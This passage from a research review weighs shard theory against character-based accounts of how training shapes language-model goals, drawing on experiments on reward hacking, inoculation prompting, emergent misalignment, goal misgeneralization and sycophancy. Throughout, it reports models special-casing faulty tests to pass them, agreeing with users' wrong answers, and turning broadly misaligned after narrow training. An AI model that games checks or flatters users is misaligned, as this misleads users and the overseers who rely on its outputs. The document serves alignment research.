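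Tice and colleagues then trained all the models in the same way, first to imitate good answers and then to learn from pairs of better and worse ones. When also instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model that had read ordinary text still chose badly 34 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent for the model that had read about well-behaved AIs. The model that had read about badly behaved AIs also ended up better than the one that had read ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that seeing bad behaviour may make it easier to remove in later training. If so, learning about bad conduct in detail doesn't necessarily move a model towards bad motives.

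The good examples also worked when they came late. After the further training, a model given them only in the last 1 percent of pretraining was two percentage points worse than one given them throughout. This counts slightly against the idea that early influences are the ones that last, although all the examples came before the training on answers.

The measurements have limits. The models chose between two written options, which is much easier than doing a long task well, and each version was too expensive to train more than once, so it's unclear how much the results vary by chance. More importantly for the dispute about reward, the further training didn't include reinforcement learning on tasks with automatic checks, such as passing a program's tests, where a model can earn reward by cheating. The results show that pretraining can make a model behave better and that this effect can last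 through some later training, but behaving well never required the models to give up reward.

### What would separate the two predictions

The argument that pretraining makes reward-seeking more likely relies on the same step as the argument that it makes good conduct more likely. Pretraining supplies a concept, the concept is active when the system receives reward, and its link to behaviour becomes stronger.

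The update rule gives the same numbers whether a general concept is "this will score well" or "this will help them." Suppose a model learns ten kinds of task, each with its own habit, and one of these concepts is weakly active on all of them, with an activity of 0.2. With the same learning rate as before, one reward on each task raises each habit's link to 0.10. The general concept gains only 0.02 each time, but it gains on every task, so its link reaches about 0.20. On an eleventh task, where none of the habits applies, the general concept is the only thing pushing the model towards a rewarded kind of answer. At this stage it raises the probability of such an answer only from 50 to 51 percent, but the effect grows with further training.

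The result could depend on how active each concept is during training and which answers get rewarded when the two conflict. If training mostly activates concepts about the user and mistaken rewards are rare, helping should gain more influence. If it often activates concepts about how a grader will judge the answer, and cheating is often rewarded, reward or something close to it should gain more. The second case is probably more common for a coding model that has access to its tests than for a chatbot giving advice about a quarrel, so both predictions could be right about different parts of the same model.

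Researchers could start with the models that Tice and colleagues released, which differ mainly in the text about AI they were trained on. They could use rewards to train each model on tasks where cheating sometimes works, then have it choose between getting reward and finishing a task. If only the models trained on ordinary text about AI came to prefer reward, the stereotype would be the likely cause. If the filtered model did too, that would be evidence against Turner's second prediction. If the model trained on good examples came to prefer reward only after longer training, as happened in Geodesic's simulation, then pretraining would only have delayed the problem. Models this small may not be capable enough to seek reward in any interesting way, so researchers would eventually have to repeat the experiment with larger ones.

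Larger models would also be harder to test. Mallen expects that an AI may not believe developers who promise it control of its own reward, since they could interrupt it and train it to behave differently. Developers could try to earn a reputation for keeping such promises. But a capable model may have read about both the honest tests and the many times researchers deceived a model to see what it would do.

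## Experiments on which concept training strengthens

Trainers usually score only a model's answer, but shard theory predicts that training will also strengthen some of the thinking that led to it. Ordinary training can't show whether this happens, since a model that thinks about cheating on its tests usually goes on to cheat. In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner (2025) separated the thinking from the cheating by training a model only on honest answers, some of which it had written while thinking about how to cheat.

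### Honest answers with suspicious reasoning

GPT-4o-mini received programming problems along with the tests its programs had to pass. One test in each set was wrong, so a program could pass them all only by treating that case specially. A system prompt, an instruction placed before the user's message, told the model to pass the tests even if it had to do this. With that prompt, the model cheated 28 percent of the time.

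The researchers sampled ten answers per problem, selected honest ones, and used another model as a judge to remove any remaining cheats. Azarbal also read many of the answers and removed two or three cheats that the judge had missed, which left 146 examples. They then used supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate examples. They kept the system prompt in one run and deleted it in the other.

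With the prompt kept, the model cheated less than before on new problems of the same kind. With the prompt deleted, it cheated more than before, although every answer it had imitated was honest. It cheated nearly as often as a model trained only on cheats with the prompt kept. (One reader objected to that last comparison, because the other model may have learned to cheat only when told to.)

The likely cause is the reasoning that the model wrote before each program. Half of the examples mentioned the tests, and 32 percent stated an intention to pass them. In one, a test gave 20 as the smallest of 10, 20 and 0. The model considered adding a workaround, then wrote a correct program. Because the researchers had deleted the instruction to pass the tests, they were training the model to think about passing them without being asked.

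If training strengthened only the final answers, cheating should have fallen in both runs. The result is good evidence against that view, at least for this task. Turner called it a win for the idea that "reward reinforces previous computations," which is close to the wording he withdrew as a general claim in 2022.

A reader pointed out that the experiment doesn't fully support that idea, because the reasoning was text and fine-tuning made every word of it more likely, just like the words of the program. The experiment shows that training can strengthen a written line of thought that leads to a good answer, but not that it strengthens the hidden computations that produced the words. Training might instead strengthen a different computation that produces the same words more easily. Researchers could test this by deleting the reasoning and training on the programs alone. Azarbal agreed that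 this would be very informative, and one commenter guessed that most of the effect would vanish.

The researchers also tested whether subliminal learning could explain the result. In subliminal learning, a model's outputs carry hidden patterns that pass on its traits to models built on the same base. This alone shouldn't affect other models, but the examples made GPT-4o cheat more too. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already cheated a lot, cheated less after the training. In every model, deleting the prompt still led to more cheating than keeping it. One reader suggested that the honest endings matter more for a model that already thinks about cheating, because it has little to learn from the suspicious reasoning.

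Azarbal and colleagues say this mechanism is almost certainly not why leading models cheat today. They found it only in this programming task and a multiple-choice version of the task.

### What kind of assistant would do this

Another explanation for the rise in cheating is that the model inferred a character from the training examples and then acted as that character would. A language model learns in pretraining to continue text by many kinds of people, so further training may change which kind of character it plays. An assistant that worries about passing faulty tests when nobody asked it to would probably game them. Shard theory predicts the same rise because concepts about passing tests were active during training, so the experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations.

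Emergent misalignment, where training on narrow bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in unrelated situations, is better evidence for the character account. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes the original case, in which a model trained to write insecure code without warning users went on to praise Nazis and give dangerous medical advice. Shard theory can explain this if a concept such as harming the user was active while the model learned to write the code.

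A stranger result is harder for shard theory to explain. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, trained GPT-4.1 on harmless questions about art, music and books, with answers that expressed unusual tastes, such as a love of out-of-tune recorder solos. The model became misaligned on unrelated questions, while a model trained on popular tastes did not. Tan and colleagues suggest that the model somehow perceives malign intent in the answers. Shard theory could explain this only if a concept like malice were active while the model praised recorder solos. That sounds unlikely, but researchers could check by measuring the model's internal activity.

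### Giving the behaviour a reason

If the model is inferring a character, an instruction that explains the behaviour should change what it infers. An assistant that writes insecure code when asked to needn't be malicious. Inoculation prompting is based on this idea. Trainers add an instruction requesting the bad behaviour, train on the same answers, then remove the instruction.

When Tan and colleagues added "You are a malicious, evil assistant" during training, misalignment fell sharply in models trained on insecure code, cheating on tasks or unusual tastes, though the models still learned each narrow behaviour. The method also works on harmless habits. GPT-4.1 learned to answer maths questions in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training examples included an instruction to speak Spanish, the model later answered other questions in English, though often still in capitals.

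The update rule used for the flattering chatbot predicts much of this without mentioning characters. Suppose a unit can cheat or hold back. The concept "this would pass the tests" is fully active, and so is "they told me to cheat" when the model is given that instruction. Imitating one example of cheating changes the links in the same way as a reward of 1 for cheating. The first concept's link to cheating starts at zero. Without the instruction, the probability of cheating, p, is 0.5, and the example adds 0.10 to that link. If the instruction is given and the model already follows instructions, so that the second link is 3, p is about 0.95 before training. The example then adds only about 0.01 to the first link, because cheating was already nearly certain.

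This predicts that an instruction should protect better if it has a stronger effect before training. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, who had the same idea independently, found this pattern. The correlation between how strongly an instruction produced the bad behaviour and how well it later protected against it ranged from 0.57 to 0.90 in four cases. They trained models on four kinds of flawed data:

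| Model | What it learned to imitate | An instruction that helped | Result after removing the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2 7B | Programs that pass only the visible test | Write code that fails on all other inputs | More correct programs and less cheating |
| Llama 3 8B | Ratings that are always higher when a review mentions ambiance | Reviews mentioning ambiance score higher | Regained most of the accuracy lost to the false cue |
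| Gemma 2B | Praise for users whose maths is always right | Behave as if the user's solution is correct | Less agreement with wrong solutions |
| Qwen 2 7B | Persuasive but abusive replies on Reddit | Write a very mean reply | Less abuse |

The restaurant review experiment is the closest to shard theory's idea of a proxy concept. In training, reviews that mentioned ambiance always had high ratings, and Wichers and colleagues reversed this in the test. Naming ambiance in the instruction kept the model from relying on it later, but naming a different cue, such as food or shoe size, worked much less well. It is hard to explain this result by saying the model took on a bad character, since relying on ambiance to rate a restaurant isn't malicious. Inoculation therefore seems to be able to work without changing the model's self-concept, so its success against insecure code isn't strong evidence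 that a character was involved there.

The update rule doesn't explain everything either. Qwen 2 had not been trained to follow instructions, and none of the four instructions made it cheat before it was trained on cheats. Yet training only on cheats with two of those instructions left it writing more correct programs than before. In the simple unit, an instruction with no initial influence gives weak protection. Both links grow together, each reaching about 1.47 when p is 0.95, and the unit still cheats 81 percent of the time once the instruction is removed.

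The same calculation applies to any phrase always present in training, whatever it means. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) cites a study by Riché and Warncke that attributes part of inoculation's effect to this. This can't explain the whole effect, because unrelated instructions did much worse in both sets of experiments. Tan and colleagues wrote a placebo that closely resembled a successful instruction but didn't mention faulty code, and it didn't prevent emergent misalignment.

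They also tested an instruction whose meaning they had taught the model. They first taught a small Qwen model that Bob speaks Spanish and Alice writes in capitals, then trained it on Spanish answers in capitals. Telling it "You are Bob" during this second training protected it against learning to answer in Spanish about as well as asking for Spanish directly did. "You are Alice" protected it less well against learning to write in capitals. So an instruction that uses a name can work through what the model has learned to associate with that name. This fits the character account, but a learned link from "Bob" to Spanish would be enough to explain it.

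How well the method works can also depend on tiny differences in wording. For the maths task, changing "Behave as if the above solution is correct" to "Respond as if…" made the instruction far less effective, which neither account predicted.

### The behaviour comes back

Removing an instruction that made bad behaviour more likely might only hide the behaviour. Dubiński and colleagues tested inoculated models with many other system prompts. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on insecure code under the "malicious, evil assistant" instruction, then told it that it was "a maximally truth-seeking AI." With that prompt, it gave misaligned answers to ordinary questions, while the original model and one trained on secure code did not.

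Another experiment used 90 questions with answers that matched Hitler's biography, mixed with 3,000 harmless examples. All 90 questions asked for answers in the same unusual format. Without inoculation, the trained models called themselves Hitler 31 percent of the time when asked for their name in that format. Most models trained with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" almost never did so once the instruction was removed. Restoring it raised the rate to nearly 100 percent. More surprisingly, the instruction "Never adopt any unexpected characters" also produced substantial rates.

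That result fits poorly with a simple version of the character account. If the instruction's meaning determined which character the model played, the word "never" should have made it less likely to play Hitler. The result makes more sense if training linked the behaviour partly to the prompt's wording, which the opposite instruction mostly shares. This is compatible with shard theory, in which learned influences are active only in some contexts, but the theory didn't predict that wording would matter more than meaning. The results also varied greatly between training runs, and with a differently worded inoculation prompt, the behaviour appeared only in response to very similar prompts.

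This pattern can also appear without inoculation. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20 percent of which were fish dishes with poisonous ingredients. The model gave no misaligned answers to someone bored on a road trip, but 8.7 percent of its answers to someone bored on a fishing trip were misaligned.

They suggest that models learn "conditional personas," or different characters for different cues. This version of the character account is close to shard theory, since a character that appears only when fish come up is also a set of learned influences active in certain contexts. The accounts still differ on how these influences become grouped. In shard theory, they grow together when similar rewards strengthen them, whereas in the character account they already belonged together in the text the model read. The fishing-trip model's behavior supports the character account, because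 the model had learned only to poison fish dishes but misbehaved in other ways too.

Most of these experiments used answers written by another model or a person. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from its own answers, which may already fit the instruction better. Dubiński and colleagues tested this by training GPT-4.1 to answer 6,000 trivia questions wrongly when instructed to. Under the original instruction, the model later gave misaligned answers 21.6 percent of the time if it had learned from another model's wrong answers, but 11.6 percent if it had learned from its own. When it had learned from its own, similar or opposite instructions also no longer triggered misaligned answers. Learning from its own answers also helped DeepSeek-V3.1, but not Qwen3-32B.

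### When the model earns reward

These experiments still relied on imitation. In reinforcement learning, an instruction to cheat also changes what the model tries. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), a testbed for studying cheating in reinforcement learning, two Qwen models cheated nearly 100 percent of the time when the instruction was present in training and almost stopped once it was removed.

Recontextualization avoids encouraging the model to cheat while it answers. The model answers under one instruction, and trainers substitute another before updating its weights. The perfect-labels experiment did this in the harmful direction by deleting an instruction that encouraged cheating. In later work with other colleagues, Azarbal and Turner applied the idea to reinforcement learning in the helpful direction, and Tan and colleagues report that it can reduce specification gaming. Shard theory and the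 character account both predict this, because an instruction that permits cheating gives the model a reason for any cheats it found.

Plain inoculation did worse in an experiment by Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*. They used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-4B on programming problems with a flawed grader. The model could write its own test function, and the grader accepted any function that ran without an error, even an empty one. After training they tested how often the model gave a wrong solution along with a test that passed itself:

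| Training method | Told it is a programmer | No system prompt | Told not to cheat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 49.8% | 41.8% | 53.6% |
| With an inoculation prompt | 42.7% | 23.3% | 39.1% |
| With a penalty for changing its default behaviour | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The inoculated models varied a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of 17.4 percentage points around the 23.3 percent. Without a system prompt, they solved 40.0 percent of problems, slightly fewer than the untrained model's 43.3 percent. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* cites a study by Wong and colleagues that also found only partial protection against cheating in reinforcement learning.

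The comparison may be unfair to recontextualization, because Zhao and colleagues describe training throughout with a prompt that encourages cheating, without changing the instruction between answering and updating. Their task comes from *Steering RL Training* (2025), and a reader asked whether that benchmark also left out the change of instruction.

Anthropic has had better results using inoculation for a different goal, reducing emergent misalignment. According to Dubiński and colleagues, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) found a large reduction in Anthropic's own reinforcement learning. Anthropic has since used inoculation in training Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview. The two findings are compatible, because a model can keep cheating where cheating earns reward without becoming worse in other ways. The character account predicts this if the instruction changes what cheating implies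 about the assistant. Shard theory also predicts it if concepts such as deceiving people were less active when the instruction permitted cheating.

*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reports that fine-tuning models on invented documents that said cheating in training was acceptable did not inoculate them against emergent misalignment from reward hacking. An instruction in the prompt may protect better because it is active during every update, whereas something the model once read may not be. That would fit shard theory, but a model might also read documents without believing them, in which case the result would not weaken the character account.

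### A default character or shared concepts

The method in the last row of the cheating results is based on a more detailed character account. Zhao and colleagues propose that a model has a default character, the helpful assistant seen without special instructions, and that this character influences its behaviour under every other prompt. On this account, training that changes the default should affect behaviour under many prompts, while training under a prompt that produces a very different character should affect behaviour only under that prompt.

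They fine-tuned 120 models to show one of four behaviours, including sycophancy, cheating and mentioning goblins. (OpenAI had found that rewarding a nerdy persona for creature metaphors made other personas talk about goblins too.) For each training prompt, they measured how far the model's internal activity was from its activity without a system prompt. The greater the distance, the less the behaviour tended to spread. The strength of this correlation averaged 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama 3.1 8B.

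The simple update rule gives a similar result without any characters. Suppose an update occurs in a situation where the concepts have activities x. It raises the action's score in another situation, with activities x′, by

η·R·(1 − p)·Σ x_i·x′_i

Each term in the sum is a concept's activity in the first situation multiplied by its activity in the second. What the model learned in one situation therefore carries over to the other if both activate the same concepts, and not at all if they have none in common. Zhao and colleagues measured distance by the angle between two sets of average activities, which depends on the same sum, so their correlation is roughly what we would expect if behaviour spread through any shared concepts.

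A further experiment suggests that the default character has unusual influence. Zhao and colleagues first trained a model with a "Playful Mentor" prompt to answer ordinary web text as it would without the prompt, then trained it to cheat under the prompt. The first step eliminated an 18.5 percentage point gap between how often the model cheated under the training prompt and under other prompts. When they instead trained the model to answer like one of three other characters under the mentor prompt, a gap of 7 to 12 points remained. The default character's influence could come from the test prompts sharing more concepts with it than with the other characters.

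Their method for reducing cheating penalises the model during reinforcement learning when its answers without a system prompt drift from the original model's. Cheating nearly disappeared even under the prompt used in training, where the penalty didn't apply directly. They think the penalty kept the model from trying cheats often enough to be rewarded for them. If so, this fits Turner's argument that a learner's existing tendencies limit which rewards it finds. The result shows that preserving those tendencies can help, but it doesn't show whether they belong to a character or to many separate shards.

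### Removing the concept during training

Prompts change many concepts at once, so they are a crude way to test which one training strengthens. Casademunt and colleagues developed a more direct method in 2025, called concept ablation fine-tuning. They remove a chosen concept's activity while the model learns, then look at how the model behaves in new situations. Tan and colleagues describe this as one of the methods that intervene on a model's internal activity during training.

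Switching off a concept sets its x to zero in the update rule, so its link can't grow. If a chatbot learned from flattering answers while its concept of approval was switched off, it would have to tie the behaviour to something else. Shard theory therefore predicts less flattery in situations where approval is the only active relevant concept. It doesn't predict that existing flattery would disappear, because the old link would work again once the researchers restored the concept.

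The character account also predicts less misalignment if researchers remove whatever represents a malicious assistant, so that result wouldn't distinguish the two accounts. A more useful experiment would remove the representation of the character in one run and the task's own concepts, such as passing tests, in another. If bad behaviour spread in the second run but not the first, that would support the character account. Researchers would still have to find the right internal activity, and the network might learn through a closely related concept they had left in place.

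In a related experiment, Zhao and colleagues replaced part of a trained model's activity with the original model's activity on the same input. When goblins appeared only under the training prompt, replacing the activity at that prompt greatly reduced them. When they appeared everywhere, replacing the activity at the markers that open every reply had a larger effect. This shows where in the input the behaviour depends on what the model learned, but it doesn't identify which concept training strengthened.

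Even a successful ablation would leave the motive uncertain. If a chatbot stopped flattering people after being trained without its concept of approval, it might care more about helping them, or it might want high scores as much as before and have learned one fewer way to get them.

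## Systems that represent one goal and act on another

Experiments that change a system's training show which concepts training can strengthen. Other researchers have examined trained systems to see whether the intended concept is present while a proxy drives the choices. The claim that this happens has three parts, and a study can support one without the others: researchers can decode the intended concept, or read it from the network's internal activity; the concept affects what the system does; and a proxy affects the system's behavior more when the two conflict. Decoding alone is weak evidence of knowledge, because a network can carry information that no later part of it uses.

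### The agent that ran past the coin

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch et al., 2021) describes an agent trained to play CoinRun, a simple video game. The agent starts at the left end of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and gets a reward of 10 for reaching a coin. During training the coin was always at the right end. When the researchers put it somewhere else, the agent usually ignored it and ran to the end of the level. The training rewards were correct, since the agent had earned them only by getting the coin.

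Placing the coin at random in just 2 percent of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level went on to collect coins placed anywhere. Varying the coin's position during training is the same idea as Turner's decoys.

The evidence is against the idea that the agent knew about the coin and didn't care. The training method also produces a "critic," which estimates how much reward is coming. Langosco and colleagues compared its estimates for 950 images with and without a coin. The estimates were much higher near the end wall, and the coin made no discernible difference. The critic and the agent also had different proxies. The critic's estimates peaked just before the wall, but when the researchers made the wall permeable, the agent ran through it all 114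 times.

The agent got the coin slightly more often than chance would suggest. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that a standard agent reached it in 59 percent of levels, compared with 55.5 percent for a baseline agent. The difference could reflect a weak interest in coins, or the trained agent could be better at avoiding monsters and lava.

A better test came from Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*. They trained helpers to decide, at each step, whether the agent should act for itself or hand over to an expert that had learned with randomly placed coins. A helper given the game screen called the expert 11.4 percent of the time when a coin was present and never when there was none. A helper given only the activity in the agent's second-to-last layer called the expert less often with a coin present (6.1 percent) than without one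 (13.4 percent), and did so mostly near ledges. Trinh and colleagues suggest that the agent doesn't represent the coin at all.

This is an inference from what the helper learned, and a direct probe of the agent's earlier layers might still find a representation of the coin. The helper may also have had a usable coin signal but not needed it because ledges worked well enough. Still, CoinRun now looks like a poor example of a system that knows the right goal, though it remains a good example of one with the wrong goal. This fits shard theory, since the agent had no pretraining to give it the concept of a coin, and detecting the coin gave it no advantage once it could detect the wall.

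Another of Langosco and colleagues' games is a better candidate. The agent collected keys and got a reward for each chest it opened with one. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so keys were scarce. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chests. Sometimes it spent the rest of the round trying to pick up the keys it already had, which the game displays in a corner of the screen. The agent could plainly recognise chests and sometimes acted on that, but keys, which were only a means to opening them, had more influence on what it did. This evidence comes only from behaviour, because the researchers didn't look for a representation of chests in the network's activity.

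### Finding the cheese

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) did examine a network's internals in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, a project Turner supervised. They studied one of the maze networks that Langosco's group had trained, which was related to the one Pope discussed. In this version, the cheese could be anywhere in the top right five-by-five block of squares. Heading for the corner got the agent close, but it still had to locate the cheese to take the last few steps, so a concept of cheese was useful to it.

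About halfway through the network, the activity consists of 128 grids of numbers, called channels. The researchers inspected them and found 11 in which high values marked the position of the cheese. They then replaced the activity in those channels with activity recorded in a different maze. The agent's most likely move at the fork between cheese and corner changed in 40 percent of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11 percent when it was in the same place. The channels therefore affect behaviour mainly by carrying the cheese's position to the rest of the network, though they evidently carry something else too.

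The researchers could also steer the agent by setting a single number out of 32,768 to a high value, which often sent the agent to the matching part of the maze. Moving the real cheese worked better, so the network must have other ways of tracking cheese they hadn't found.

Whether the proxy has more influence than the cheese depends on the maze. The researchers looked at about 5,000 mazes where the routes to the cheese and the corner split, and the agent reached the cheese in 71.4 percent of them. Predictions based on three distances, such as how far the cheese was from the fork, were correct 82.4 percent of the time. That is only 11 points better than always guessing "cheese", so a good deal about the agent's choices remained unexplained. The agent was more attracted to cheese that was close in a straight line, even after allowing for the number of steps needed to reach it, which is much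 like the donut shard.

Mini and colleagues also recorded how the network's activity changed when they added cheese to a maze. Subtracting that difference from the network's activity made the agent much less likely to go for the cheese, but adding it a second time had no effect. With a similar edit for the corner, adding the difference attracted the agent to the corner, and subtracting it had no effect. The two effective edits still worked when applied together, which suggests that the cheese and the corner influence the agent at least partly separately.

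The researchers describe these edits as working on the network's motivations. I'd make a weaker claim, because removing the cheese signal often had the same effect as hiding the cheese. In the standard model of an agent, that changes the agent's beliefs about the maze but not its values. Cases where the signal is present and the agent goes elsewhere are more relevant. When the researchers copied in the activity for cheese that was far from the corner, the agent ignored it. This is close to the knowing–caring gap, although they only illustrate it with example mazes and don't say how often it happens.

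### Birds and backgrounds

Systems that only label pictures demonstrate all three findings most clearly. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) used Waterbirds, a dataset of bird photographs pasted onto backgrounds. A classifier has to label each bird as a waterbird or a landbird. In the standard version, 95 percent of the training pictures have a matching background, such as a waterbird on water, so the background is a good proxy for the type of bird.

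Kirichenko and colleagues varied that percentage, then tested each classifier on ordinary pictures and on birds against plain grey. The table gives its accuracy on whichever group of pictures it handled worst, such as waterbirds on land:

| Training pictures with a matching background | Accuracy with backgrounds | Accuracy on plain grey |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
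| 100% | 38.4% | 94% |

With only two possible answers, the 38.4 percent accuracy in the last row is worse than guessing, so the background usually decided the answer when it conflicted with the bird. Yet the same classifier could identify the bird almost perfectly once the background was gone. It had learned the right feature and could act on it, but the proxy had more influence on its answers when the two conflicted.

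The researchers also found that the classifier's score for a picture was roughly the score for the bird plus the score for the background. This is how the simple unit in the update rule adds up approval and benefit. If the trouble lies in how much weight each feature gets, it should be possible to fix it without teaching the network anything new about birds. They discarded the final layer of a classifier trained on the standard dataset and trained a new one on a small set of pictures in which the background was no guide. The rest of the network stayed as it was. Accuracy on the worst group rose from 74.9 to 92.9 percent. (Average accuracy fell from 98.1 to 94.2 percent, because the background had been a useful clue in most pictures.)

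The method also helped on a language task. Pope had described models that rely on shallow cues to judge how two sentences are related. In one dataset for this task, words like "no" and "never" often appear when the sentences contradict each other. Retraining the last layer raised accuracy on the worst-performing group from 65.9 to 74.7 percent, so here too the model had learned more than it was using.

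Like chatbots, these networks were pretrained on large collections of photographs or text. To see what happens without pretraining, Kirichenko and colleagues trained networks from scratch on pairs of stacked images. The top image was an easy handwritten digit, and the bottom one was harder to classify. When both always predicted the label, the network relied entirely on the top digit and got every picture wrong in the group where it did worst. A simple classifier could still decode the bottom image from the network's activity if it showed another digit or a piece of clothing, but the network hadn't learned cars and trucks well enough for this to work. When the top digit predicted the label correctly only 99 percent of the time, the classifier could decode the cars and trucks too.

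A network can fail to learn the intended concept if a proxy matches it perfectly in training and is much easier to learn, as may have happened in CoinRun. A few training examples where the proxy and the concept differ can prevent this.

Replacing the last layer doesn't always work. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, found that classifiers retrained this way on medical data were still susceptible to false cues. In Kirichenko and colleagues' tests on classifiers that rely on an object's texture more than its shape, a new last layer raised the share of decisions based on shape from 21.4 to 34 percent, while training a whole network on images without the usual textures raised it to 81.4 percent. In such cases the preference for the proxy seems to be spread through the network, and adjusting the final weights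 can't remove it. The bird experiments show how a classifier can represent one feature and rely on another, but a classifier doesn't pursue anything, so they only partly support a claim about motives.

### Agreeing with a wrong answer

Sycophancy allows a similar test in language models. When a model agrees with a user's wrong answer, researchers check whether its internal activity still represents the right one. They usually use a probe, a simple classifier trained to detect specific information in that activity.

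Two papers show that a model's internal activity differs when it gives in to a user, but not that the model represents the right answer at the time. In *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026), probes separated sycophantic from other activity with a score of 0.98 for Gemma-3-12B and 0.91 for Llama-3.1-8B, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. *Sycophantic Anchors* (2026) examines models that reason in writing before they answer. After each sentence, the model's activity predicted how strongly it was leaning towards the user's wrong answer, explaining up to 74 percent of the variation.

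Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, claims that models detect when a user is wrong. He studied attention heads, the components that move information from one part of a text to another, in twelve open models of various sizes. He ranked the heads by how differently they behaved when a user was wrong and when a user was right, then ranked them again using true and false statements with no user involved. In the median model, two thirds of the top heads were the same in both rankings. He interprets these shared heads as carrying a common signal for "this is wrong."

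The signal affects behaviour. Silencing the shared heads in a small model, Gemma-2-2B, raised how often it agreed with users who were wrong from 28 to 81 percent, while its accuracy at judging facts went from 69 to 70 percent. Accuracy also held steady in Qwen3-8B, but at 50 percent, which is no better than guessing on true-or-false questions. In Gemma-2-27B, removing the signal raised agreement from 10.5 to 100 percent.

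The heads' signal seems to have something to do with being factually wrong, and not only with the model being about to disagree. Pandey has some evidence for this. When models agreed or disagreed about contested opinions, which have no right answer, many of the same heads were involved, but they produced quite a different signal.

Pandey's title still claims more than this establishes. He averages the signal over prompts in which the user is wrong, whether or not the model agreed, and Gemma-2-2B did not agree in most of them, so a strong average could come mainly from those cases. He also concludes that the heads that detect a false statement drive agreement with it, which is hard to reconcile with agreement rising when he silences them. More plausibly, these heads reduce sycophancy but are sometimes too weak to prevent it.

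*Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* looks only at cases where the model gave in, and finds something different. Around layer 12 of Llama-3.1-8B, the user's opinion starts to influence the position where the model will answer, but the model doesn't begin retrieving an answer until layer 17. Probes on the heads that retrieve it found the correct answer when the user gave no opinion, and the user's answer when the user gave one. The opinion therefore appears to make the model retrieve the wrong answer, rather than discard the right one after retrieving it.

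Separate attention heads in earlier layers carry the user's opinion. Silencing them removed most of the sycophancy and hardly affected accuracy on plain questions, though in Mistral and Gemma models the opinion was spread over more heads. Mostly the same heads were involved when the user described an answer without naming it, for example by calling hydrogen the lightest and most abundant element.

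The two studies can both be right. A model could register that something is wrong with the user's claim without retrieving the correct answer, and probes on a few heads can't rule out that the answer is represented elsewhere in the network. But the second result counts against the simplest account, in which a chatbot has retrieved the correct answer and chooses to flatter the user instead. The chatbot still knows the answer in a weaker sense, because it could have answered correctly if asked differently.

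When the user only asks "Are you sure?", there is no suggested answer to retrieve, and a largely different set of heads becomes important. Several of them strongly encode the model's original, correct answer and seem to suppress it. The correct answer is decodable here and does affect behaviour, but in the wrong direction, by identifying which answer to suppress.

### What the measurements can miss

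Truth probes have a problem much like the one facing Turner's trainers. If researchers train a probe only on conversations where the model is supposed to answer truthfully, the true answer is always the expected one, so the probe could have learned to detect either. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) points out that a probe that tracks the expected answer will look like a truth detector that usually picks the false answer when researchers use it on conversations where the model is supposed to deceive and there are two possible answers. In that setting, a score of 0.1 for detecting truth is the same result as a score of 0.9 for detecting the expected answer. Researchers might conclude that the model had hidden or lost the truth, when another probe could still find it. Finding it would show that the truth is decodable, but not whether the model believes or uses it.

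Transplanting activity between runs has a different weakness, which is that it brings in information from another run. In *Not Just RLHF* (2026), a model faced other agents who gave a wrong answer. It assigned the correct answer a probability of 0.176 when the agents were unanimous and 0.842 when one dissented. Copying the activity of layers 14 to 18 from the run with a dissenter into the unanimous run raised the probability from 0.176 to 0.599. This is good evidence that social pressure acts through those layers. But the copied activity came from a run where the model was doing well, so the result can't show that the correct answer was already present in the model under pressure.

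*The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* (2026), a study of reasoning models under repeated pressure from a user, avoids both problems by reading the models' probabilities for the answer letters. In 84 percent of the failures it examined this way, the correct letter was still the most probable one immediately after the written reasoning, so the failure apparently occurs between the reasoning and the final answer. According to the paper, this method measures what a model is inclined to output and doesn't identify an internal concept, but the result is still some of the better evidence that a model can reach the right answer and then give the user's answer instead.

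These studies show that a user's opinion can outweigh the correct answer, but they don't show that approval is the proxy, because the effect has several possible explanations. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* finds that models also revise their answers in response to outside sources, and more so when the source seems better supported. Some of the same internal components matter for both kinds of revision, so reducing sycophancy might also make a model worse at taking in useful information. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) instead argues that the usual chatbot behaviour comes from avoiding conflict, and that different kinds of sycophancy have separate internal representations even when their outputs look alike.

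In shard theory, overrating users' claims as evidence and avoiding conflict are different concepts with different links to behaviour. A model that overrates users' claims should improve when it gets a better source. A model that avoids conflict should withhold unwelcome facts even when doing so would earn it no praise. The experiments therefore show more clearly that something outweighs the truth than what that something is.

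### When a released model stops agreeing

Pandey compared the internals of Llama-3.1-70B and Llama-3.3-70B, which Meta built from the same pretrained model with different later training. The older model agreed with users who were wrong 39 percent of the time, and the newer one did so 3.5 percent of the time. The overlap between the heads used for the two tasks changed little, from 57 of the top 72 in the older model to 51 in the newer one. But removing the "this is wrong" signal raised agreement by 27 percentage points in the newer model, compared with 10.5 in the older one.

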